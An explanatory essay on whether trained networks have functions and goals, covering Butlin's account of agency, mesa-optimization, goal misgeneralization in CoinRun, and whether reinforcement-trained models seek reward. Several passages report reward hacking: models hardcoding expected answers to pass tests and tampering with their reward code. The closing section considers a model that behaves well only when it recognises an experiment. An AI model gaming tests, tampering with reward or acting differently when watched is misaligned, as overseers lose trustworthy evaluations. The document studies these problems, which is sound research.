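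Researchers can often find out what training favoured in a neural network by disabling part of it and measuring how much worse it performs. If the developers saved copies during training, researchers can repeat the test on each copy. Palaeontologists have no comparable way to test what selection favoured in an extinct animal.

Garson's theory, which extends selected-effect functions to learning, is harder to apply because it requires competition. Training adjusts all the weights in a network to lower the same penalty, and one weight doesn't gain by another's loss. Reinforcement learning comes closer, because a model may write several answers to one problem, and training then makes the better ones more likely and so the others less likely. Butlin avoids the difficulty by following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who in 2018 counted natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate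 sources of function. Both processes allow complicated systems to produce results reliably. Boorse's leaking hose has been through neither, so it has no function on this account.

### What the developers wanted

A trained network is also an artefact, and artefacts have functions because of what people make them for. An inventor's first flying machine is for flying even if it never leaves the ground, whereas a selected-effect function requires a history of success. A network could therefore have one function because of what its makers intended and a different one because of what training selected.

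Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a woman, Lucie, a credit score of 550, so she doesn't get a mortgage. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, which don't answer her question, and then explains how the network was trained. Programmers had a database of millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted the network until its scores came close to the assessors'. With different data, the same network could have learned to guess people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever think the meaning of a system's outputs depends partly on facts outside the system, such as how it was trained.

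Suppose the old assessors had marked people down for living in certain streets, whether or not people there repaid their loans. SmartCredit's function as an artefact is to estimate whether applicants will repay, because that is what the bank wanted it for. But training kept the weights that reproduced the assessors' scores, including their prejudice. When SmartCredit marks Lucie down for her address, it does what training shaped it to do, but not what the bank made it for. A heart had no designer, so the question of which function is meant doesn't arise. For SmartCredit, it would be pointless to argue over which function is the real one, but someone who calls the score a malfunction should say which one they mean.

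### Predicting errors from the training task

If training is like selection, knowing what a network had to do in training should help us predict how it behaves, just as knowing how an animal lives helps biologists predict its abilities. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored food.

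In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models and called it the "teleological approach". Pretraining had rewarded the models for predicting likely text, so the researchers expected them to do better when the right answer was likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

One such task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a one-place shift turns "cat" into "dbu". A person who knows the method can decode nonsense as reliably as sense. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, got 51 per cent of the messages right when they were ordinary sentences and only 13 per cent when they were unlikely strings of words. It also did much better with a 13-place shift than with a two-place shift. The 13-place shift is about 60 times more common in Internet text than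 the two-place shift because people often use it to hide spoilers. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain such errors. A system that is unsure how to decode a message should judge each candidate by both how well it fits the cipher and how common it is in general. Suppose the system estimates, imperfectly, that the right answer fits ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is thirty times as common. The system should then favor the wrong answer by three to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training on prediction should make models behave roughly as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

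In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 after using reinforcement learning to train it to reason step by step. They found that o1 was much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. It handled rare and common versions of most tasks about equally well until the tasks got harder. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that earlier models also improved when prompted to decode one letter at a time, though their results were still far from perfect.

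These percentages are out of date. Current models are far more capable than o1, and many can write and run a short program that decodes the message exactly. But McCoy and colleagues predicted only that unlikely answers would be harder than likely ones, not that they would be impossible, so later improvements don't refute them. A better reason for caution is that o1 had two kinds of training, and McCoy and colleagues attributed its improvement to one, reinforcement learning, and its remaining errors to the other, text prediction. Almost any mixture of successes and errors would fit that explanation unless someone specifies beforehand how strong each influence should be.

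McCoy and colleagues' results also don't show that predicting text is the model's goal. The researchers compare the model's errors with human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a skeleton that evolved for four legs. Our ancestors' walking on four legs helps explain the pain, but it isn't a goal of the people who have it.

### Why AlexNet has functions but no goal

Butlin uses AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, to show why functions are not enough for goals. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, which means training on examples labelled with the right answers. For each training photograph, the network assigned a probability to every category, and the training program compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the weights. Suppose a pattern of activity inside the network came to occur whenever the photograph showed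 a panda. Training would then have preserved the connection between that pattern and the answer "panda", so the connection would have a function.

AlexNet even meets a well-known standard for action. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system's behaviour counts as action if:

1. some internal state of the system goes along with a feature of its environment,
2. the system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and
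3. it learns this partly because the state goes along with that feature.

A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets Dretske's conditions, and so does AlexNet when it labels pandas. Yet it would be odd to say that AlexNet is pursuing a goal. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too easy to satisfy.

He thinks AlexNet lacks a goal because of how it learned. After each photograph, the feedback gave the correct answer, and AlexNet's own answer did not affect which photograph came next, so it could not learn to give one answer now for the sake of something later. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the feedback is only a number, the reward, and each action affects the situation the system faces next. To do well, the system must learn which actions lead to situations where it can get a high reward, including actions that bring no reward themselves.

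Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and bases his definition of an agent on it. An agent's responses to its inputs must be at least partly learned. The process that shapes those responses must also use information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must work to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. On his account, all agents have goals and nothing else does. Goals belong to whole systems because only the whole system acts over an episode.

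### How a worthless key gains value

Butlin's main example of such learning is Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it moves the estimate part of the way towards a better one:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

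Imagine a game in which the player can pick up a key, which scores nothing, and then open a door, which scores 10. Or it can take a coin, which scores 2 and ends the game. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let the system try both routes once in each round. The estimates for the key and the door then change as follows:

1. In the first round, picking up the key earns nothing, and the estimate for opening the door is still 0, so the estimate for the key stays at 0.
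2. Opening the door earns 10, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5.
3. In the second round, picking up the key still earns nothing, but it now leads to an action with an estimate of 5. Its own estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25.

| After round | Door | Key | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 1.75 |

From the second round on, the system rates the key above the coin, though the key has never earned a point. With more rounds the estimates approach 10, 9 and 2. In 2015 researchers combined this method with a neural network to make DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, about as well as people do.

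Besides using Q-learning, a system can qualify by averaging the total reward that has followed each action in the past, or by building a model of its environment and searching ahead. Butlin excludes a system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next. He also excludes a planner whose programmer supplied a complete map, because it has learned nothing.

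Having a goal in this sense requires less than experimenters look for in rats, and Butlin says that his account isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. Suppose the door becomes worthless after the third round, before the system plays again. The estimate for the key is still 4.5, so the system would pick it up at the next opportunity, like an overtrained rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants. A system that searched ahead with a model would take the coin instead as soon as the model included the change. So Butlin can say that the Q-learning system has a goal, but not that it represents opening the door as its goal.

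### The copy that behaves the same

Someone could record what the trained player does in every situation, including when it picks up the key, and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin nevertheless thinks that only the original has a goal, because its own learning took account of where the key leads. Where the key leads explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, by explaining the examples it was trained on.

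This verdict is consistent with the rest of Butlin's account, in which goals depend on history, and he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. But if the copy is exact, the distinction doesn't help anyone predict what it will do when somebody moves the door. Nagel's tests of plasticity and persistence, which depend only on behaviour, would give both networks the same goal. Butlin's account is therefore more useful for explaining how a system came to behave as it does than for predicting what it will do next.

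Engineers often stop training a system before they put it to use, so it can no longer learn. Because Butlin emphasizes history, he still counts such a system as an agent if past learning of the right kind explains what it does now. If agency required ongoing learning, a chatbot, whose weights normally stay fixed while people talk to it, could not qualify.

### From predicting text to long tasks

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models with only pretraining, such as GPT-3, are not agents. Pretraining resembles AlexNet's training because the feedback is the correct next word and the model's guess doesn't affect the text it sees next. When people use the model, each word it produces does become part of its next input, and it would help to choose words for what they make possible later, but pretraining never rewarded the model for doing that. A model might learn to consider which words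 could come later, but Butlin thinks it still isn't an agent if it does this only to guess the next word better.

He has since softened this verdict. According to Sorbonne Université's teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, his later article "The agency in language agents" treats a chatbot without further training as a borderline case of agency, which depends on whether it learns systematically enough from its prompt. Chatbots trained with human ratings count as agents, but in a limited way. Because the ratings apply to single replies, training can teach a model to choose words for the sake of the reply, but not replies for the sake of the conversation.

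Butlin is more confident about systems that add memory and a list of goals to a language model. One example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters. At each step, the software prompts a language model with a character's biography, goals and relevant memories to generate the character's next action. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions. Butlin counts these characters as agents, although what they learn is stored as text and doesn't change the model's weights.

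Companies trained many of the models they released in 2025 and 2026 with reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model learning to repair software might open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and try again, with a reward at the end if the tests pass. Its actions determine what it reads next, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. A simple method makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, which resembles averaging the rewards that followed each action. This kind of training seems to meet Butlin's conditions clearly. It also lengthens the episode, so the model could have goals that extend over hours of work instead of a single reply.

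But some of what such a model does may not be action in Butlin's sense. He thinks systems become agents gradually, as learning of the right kind comes to explain more of what they do. A coding model may check a file before editing it because attempts that included the check earned more reward, but begin its report with a stock phrase that comes from pretraining. Someone who only reads its output can't easily tell which explanation applies.

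The case of the copy also arises in practice, because developers often train a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one that learned by reinforcement. If the imitation were perfect, Butlin would have to say that only the larger model has goals, even when both delete the same file for no good reason. The smaller model's lack of goals in this sense should not reassure a company deciding whether to give it access to files.

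Butlin also distinguishes goals from desires. According to Sorbonne Université, he uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds but sees no point in doing so. Butlin thinks that real desires must take part in practical reasoning, and that a creature must acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them coherent. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers simply gave them their goals. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini reply that such systems would already have beliefs and desires under most leading theories of the mind. In the abstract of a forthcoming chapter listed on PhilPeople, Butlin still writes that many AI systems "arguably pursue goals".

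### Critics and behavioural tests

Some critics doubt that language model agents are coherent enough for talk of goals. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object that people design and use these systems as if they were "normal agents" that can sustain coherent goals in different contexts. They argue that the systems inherit the faults of their underlying language models, such as making things up and yielding to prompts designed to bypass their rules, and that adding memory and tools doesn't fix this. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption, shared by Butlin and most AI researchers, that agency is purely a property of an individual system. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose that an agent's history, repertoire and surroundings always influence its goals, and that its actions and goals change all three in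 turn. This condition looks harder than Butlin's for a system with fixed weights to meet.

Perrier and Bennett's objection doesn't refute Butlin, because his definition doesn't depend on how steadily a system pursues its goal. A badly trained DQN would still be an agent under it. But most people who say that a chatbot has a goal expect it to keep that goal when a request is reworded, and experiments have to test whether it does.

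*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which a language model agent moved around a grid towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent reliably fetched the key it needed to get through. In another, the experimenters removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. They found that the agent still behaved differently than it did on the same grid without a key.

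We would expect the first result from a system that is sensitive to instrumental value. The second suggests that the agent partly responds to keys as such, perhaps because keys in stories and games nearly always open something. The plankton that follow light into a predator's jaws make a similar mistake. Both results can be true of one agent, so reporting only the first would be misleading.

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 20 situations in which each of two starting states could lead to either of two outcomes. In one situation, the first state led to the good outcome 70 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, the states should be worth 7 and 2. The preferences of more capable models fitted this kind of pattern better. Q-learning produces the same relation between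 means and ends. But people who write about their choices also tend to prefer whatever makes a good outcome more likely, so a model could have learned the pattern by predicting their text. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's training made it sensitive to instrumental value in Butlin's sense.

### Whether training gives internal states a meaning

Many philosophers also use functions to explain how one thing can represent another. On teleosemantic theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Toads with that state caught more flies, so selection preserved it. Philosophers who hold this view can therefore describe a toad that snaps at a speck of dirt as making a mistake.

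Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can do the same for language models. Sceptics reply that a language model learns only to predict words, so its internal states can only be about words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that keeping track of the world may be a good way to predict words. For instance, a model would be better at continuing a physics textbook if it had some grasp of physics.

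Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Researchers trained a second program to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they altered the activity to correspond to a different position, the model's predictions changed to match. So the model was using this information, and it's hard to deny that some of its internal states represent the board.

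Text about the world is a harder case than Othello, where the list of moves determines the board position. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that further training with human ratings can connect a model's states to the world. If people rate answers partly on truth, training favours states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that such a connection wouldn't show that the model understands anything.

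In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that such training is too marginal to make so large a difference, since models like GPT-3 already wrote impressive text without it. Grindrod also argues that a model could learn to predict a complicated artificial language whose words refer to nothing, so success at prediction can't by itself connect a model to the world.

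The first argument seems weak. A short period of selection can give an old feather a new function, and a model's functions likewise depend on what the later training preserved, not on how long it lasted or how impressive the model already was. Reinforcement learning has also become a much larger part of training since GPT-3. The second argument is better, but it only shows that pretraining doesn't have to produce states that track the world. On a teleosemantic theory, functions depend on actual history, and existing models learned from text that people wrote about real things.

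A stronger reason for doubt is that pretraining feedback depends only on words. A toad that snaps at dirt goes hungry, whatever its visual system registers. But if a book gives the wrong height for a mountain, training penalizes the model for predicting the right one. Tracking the world helps the model only as far as the text is accurate, so it isn't clear whether the function of its states is to track mountains or what people write about them.

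Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a similar problem about resemblance. Researchers have found, for example, that language models arrange colour words internally in a way that partly matches how similar the colours look. This isn't enough for a model to represent colours, because almost anything resembles something else in some respect. The model must also use the resemblance in a way that explains its success at a task. Rats appear to do this with brain cells that respond to particular places. The connections between these cells mirror the layout of the rats' surroundings and may help them plan a route. Williams thinks language models may do something similar, but that this hasn't yet been shown.

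Reinforcement learning on practical tasks changes the feedback. When a model edits a program and a computer runs it, the reward depends on what the program does, regardless of what anyone has written about it. If one of the model's states misrepresents the program, the model will probably receive less reward, much as a toad that snaps at dirt misses a meal. This is a good reason to think that some of the model's states have the function of tracking the program, but a weaker reason to think that any of them represents a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but find it inconclusive whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to be best explained by beliefs and desires.

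## 2019 onward: when a trained system pursues something other than its training objective

People like sweet food because sweetness was a good sign of energy where their ancestors lived, as it is in ripe fruit, and those who sought it out left more offspring. The function of the taste is therefore to get people to eat energy-rich food. But people also enjoy diet drinks, which taste sweet and supply almost no energy. Someone who drinks one reaches the goal of tasting something sweet without performing the function of getting energy, like Larry Wright's plankton in a tank with a lamp.

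Contraception is a more telling case because the people who use it understand what they are doing. Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children. Many people know this, still feel the desire, and take a pill to avoid having children, so knowing why the desire evolved has not made them want them.

Selection can favour X without the organism wanting X. Like selection, training preserves whatever does well by some measure, which raises the question of whether a system trained to maximize X necessarily wants X.

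### What a system is for and what it searches for

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished a system's purpose, which is what someone or something optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible caps for one that would do so. The cap does no searching itself, so it has no goal.

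The word "purpose" in "Risks from Learned Optimization" means roughly what philosophers of biology call a function. The paper's definition of a "goal" is more demanding than most of those biologists and philosophers had proposed. A system has a goal only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by a standard it explicitly represents. Butlin's definition of an agent, for example, doesn't require this.

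Training is a search through possible weights for those that do well on the training objective, which programmers choose. It could find a network that runs its own search by making plans, predicting their results and picking the plan whose result scores best. The network's standard for scoring results is whatever happened to work well during training, so it can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word they took to mean the opposite of "meta".

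In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the training doors are red. A system that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would earn the same reward in training. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

Developers can therefore fail in two ways. They may reward the wrong thing, as the bank did when it trained SmartCredit on prejudiced scores, or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else. Hubinger and colleagues named these the outer and inner alignment problems.

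"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) uses human beings as evidence that a trained system can pursue something other than its training objective. Evolution produced brains that plan, and people use them for ends of their own, such as a life without children. The paper calls this comparison "an evocative analogy" that would not stand up to intense scrutiny. It also notes that most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and merely follow rules that selection has favoured. The argument establishes that a mismatch is possible, but the paper reports no experiment in which a network acquired an unintended goal.

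### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on goal misgeneralization. This occurs when a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that coincided with the training objective only during training.

Their best-known example uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

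A success rate alone could have hidden this. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels. But a simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. They also saw the trained agent jump endlessly against the end wall with the coin visible behind the agent.

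This is an unusual kind of overfitting. The network picked up an accident of its training data, as in ordinary overfitting, but the agent kept its skills and used them to get to the wrong place, whereas an agent that had lost its skills would run into an enemy and stop. The difference matters because a capable system heading for the wrong place can do more harm than an incapable one.

"It wants the end of the level" could still mean at least two things, so Langosco and colleagues ran another test with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The three obvious goals predict different behaviour:

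| Goal | When the coin is elsewhere | When the wall is passable |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
| Reach the wall | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs past the coin | Goes through the wall |
| *What the agent did* | *Usually ran past the coin* | *Went through, 114 times out of 114* |

The third goal fits best. During training, one part of the network, the actor, chose moves, while another, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. Oddly, the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Only the actor chooses moves, so it seems better to call the critic's output a mistaken forecast than a second goal. Still, someone who had looked only at the critic would have named the wrong goal for the agent.

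These results leave several possibilities open. The agent may have been slightly drawn to coins, since it missed them less often than an agent that could not see them would have. Because it always started on the left, "get away from the start" fits its behaviour about as well as "keep moving right". It might even have wanted reward, and run past the coin because it expected reward at the right-hand end, where it had always come before. Bennett warned that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only to someone who already knows what it believes, and the same applies to this agent.

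We also do not know whether the agent represented any destination, since a rule such as "run right and jump over things" would produce much the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

The problem was easy to fix once researchers knew about it. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent find coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's own method, in which the system proposed two candidate rewards and a person picked the right one. This raised the system's success rate to 71.7 per cent. All three remedies add information that separates the coin from the end of the level, which developers can only do if they have anticipated that the system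 might confuse the two.

### When a means outlives its use

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The same failure can occur when the match is imperfect, as in another of Langosco and colleagues' games. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

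Langosco and colleagues suggest that training might favour such substitutes because they may be simpler to detect than the intended goal and often occur more frequently, which gives an agent more chances to learn from them. For people, food is a similar substitute for reproductive success. A person can tell within minutes whether a meal was good, but its effect on how many grandchildren they have takes a generation to appear.

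Researchers rewarded an agent in a maze game for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training rewards were consistent with following either colour or shape, so the choice shows which feature the agent had learned to follow. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things.

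### Whether trained systems seek reward

A standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Taken literally, this description attributes the same goal to every such agent.

In 2022 several AI safety researchers objected that this confuses what reward does to a system with what the system seeks. In the simplest methods, the training program uses the reward to adjust the weights, but the network never receives it as an input. This kind of training is more like breeding from the dogs that sit than giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. If a model gets reward for repairing programs, training strengthens whatever inside the model led to the repair, and that may involve error messages rather than reward.

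Training that selects for reward does not necessarily produce a system that seeks reward. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, yet people do not generally try to have as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the right-hand end of a video game level.

Critics have made three good replies:

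- The argument fits the simplest training methods best. Some systems predict how much reward each plan would bring and choose the plan accordingly, so an estimate of reward enters into the decision itself.
- A language model has read a great deal about reward, including stories of AI systems that crave it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore already occur in the model, ready for training to strengthen. One of the original proponents now accepts this.
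- Developers train models on many different tasks. "Work out what the grader checks and do that" could earn reward on all of them, while a liking for tidy code would help on only a few.

These replies make it plausible that some language models seek reward, but don't show that any do. Reports of "reward hacking" don't settle the question either, because the phrase has two meanings. It can mean finding an unintended way to do the task, as when a model writes the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests, or going after the reward itself, as when a model alters the code that computes its reward. The first is common. When Anthropic's researchers led versions of Claude step by step towards the second, the models tampered with their own reward in far fewer than one in a hundred trials.

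A more direct test of whether a model seeks reward would make it choose between finishing the task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. A model that reliably chose the reward, across many kinds of task, would be seeking reward in a clear sense. Its stated reasons are weaker evidence, since "to get a high reward" may just be its phrase for doing well.

Recent work has proposed more motivations that training might produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares the predictions that powerful systems will pursue reward for its own sake, that they will have a mixture of habits suited to different contexts, and that they will have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these systems could do very well in training, the third if it worked out that earning reward now would help it reach its goal later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*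 argues that reward-seeking seems likely because it is a simple goal and does not depend on that extra reasoning, but that several similar goals share these advantages. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in use, depending on their motives. The same post acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

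Abel and colleagues report that the "reward hypothesis", the idea that designers can express every goal as a reward, holds only for preferences that meet five conditions. One condition is that any two outcomes can be compared, which some philosophers deny of, for example, happiness and justice. Even when designers can express a goal perfectly as a reward, a system they train on that reward may not have the goal.

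### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

If the training objective doesn't determine a system's goal, researchers need some way of testing for one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. Their score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* actions,

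score = average of ln *p* − ln(1/*n*)

where *p* is the probability that the goal hypothesis gave to the action the system took. "It wants the cheese" doesn't say how reliably the system gets what it wants, so we use whichever level of reliability fits its behaviour best.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time:

1. The best-fitting version of "it wants the cheese" gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away.
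2. The average of ln *p* is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
3. Random guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

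The same arithmetic shows what went wrong in CoinRun. If the coin is always on the right, an agent that always moves right along a corridor scores 0.69 for both "get the coin" and "go right". If the coin is on the left half the time, the agent moves towards it only half the time. Its score for the coin drops to 0, even though the agent has not changed, while its score for going right stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the conditions in which it is taken, and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

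MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives any system that behaves predictably the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, just as a bottle cap could be said to aim at behaving like a bottle cap. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. They also proved that when a system influences an outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. So the score doesn't show whether the system pursues the intermediate state for itself or as a means.

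### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with a different score:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

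Researchers asked eight models to build towers from blocks in a simulation. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and a model could measure it as often as it liked, but with a random error each time. The researchers first gave each model the measuring task alone and recorded its errors. They then calculated how high a tower the model would build if it measured that well and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose a random pair of blocks makes a 15-centimetre tower, and a model with these errors could build one of 17 centimetres but builds one of 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

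Most models fell short of 1 on some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once.

Companies have since released far more capable models, so these scores are of historical interest. The method is still useful, but a low score has more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which would conflict with careful measuring. The researchers' tests covered only how well the models pursued a goal stated in the prompt, not any goals the models might have acquired in training.

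### Rotating the maze and reading the map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an experiment closer to the test needed for CoinRun. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, had to find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating the grids, reflecting them, and swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference to how well the model did. An agent that had only learned to go right would have failed, so the result rules out the kind of substitute goal that Langosco and colleagues found.

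The model was less reliable when the grid contained the useless key. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another test, it had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent on the same grid without a key. This resembles the behaviour of the agent that hoarded keys, except that here the behaviour probably came from pretraining on text.

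The researchers also trained a second network to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and it was right for about 70 per cent of squares. On average it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. This matters for goal attribution because a model may make a bad move when it has represented the grid wrongly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent would have been right on the decoded one. Some of these would match by chance, since more than one of the four directions can be best, but the comparison is still the right one because it begins to separate the goal a system pursues from what it takes to be true, which the CoinRun experiment could not do.

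It is less clear whether the model used this map. In Othello-GPT, altering the internal board changed the predicted moves to match. Here, altering the activity in a single layer where the researchers had read the map had no effect. They could change the model's moves only by altering every layer at once. The model may use the map in some more spread-out way, or it may contain the map without using it.

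### The case that models have no stable goals

Some researchers would say that all these experiments look for goals that the systems don't have. A language model takes up whatever task the prompt describes, and a small change of wording may alter how it does the task. Everitt and colleagues found that a model's results improved when they told it to "really go for it" and got worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. They raise the possibility that language models "aren't best understood as agents at all". The useless key also supports this view, since a system that consistently pursued its goal ought to ignore it.

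This is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one conversation. But a goal that changes with the instructions is still a goal. A taxi driver has a new destination with every passenger and steers steadily towards each. In MacDermott and colleagues' formal version of this point, anyone measuring the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions has to include the instruction in what they measure. Everitt and colleagues also found some stability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down.

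The claim that models have no goals even within a task therefore seems too strong. Whether they have goals of their own that persist regardless of the prompt is still open, because both experiments gave the model a goal and measured how well it pursued it. Testing this would require varying the instructions and checking whether the model kept pursuing the same goal.

### What a training history can support

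Suppose developers disclose only that they rewarded a coding model whenever its programs passed their tests. This supports the functional claim that the model edits code as it does because similar edits earned reward. If Butlin is right, it also supports the claim that the model has some goal or other. And it makes some goals unlikely, since training would tend to remove any that regularly lowered the model's reward.

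The training history doesn't show which of the remaining goals the model has, because working programs, passed tests, satisfied users and reward itself nearly always occurred together. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to create a situation where they conflict, for example by supplying a faulty test that only a broken program can pass. If the model breaks the program, that is evidence against working programs as its goal, but the other three remain possible and need their own tests, just as the wall, another possible goal, needed its own test in CoinRun.

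Such experiments work best on systems that can't distinguish them from real use. A capable model that recognized the faulty test as part of an experiment might repair the program properly because it expected the experimenter to approve. It would then behave the same way whether its goal was a working program or approval, and the experimenter would have to examine the model's internals to tell which.

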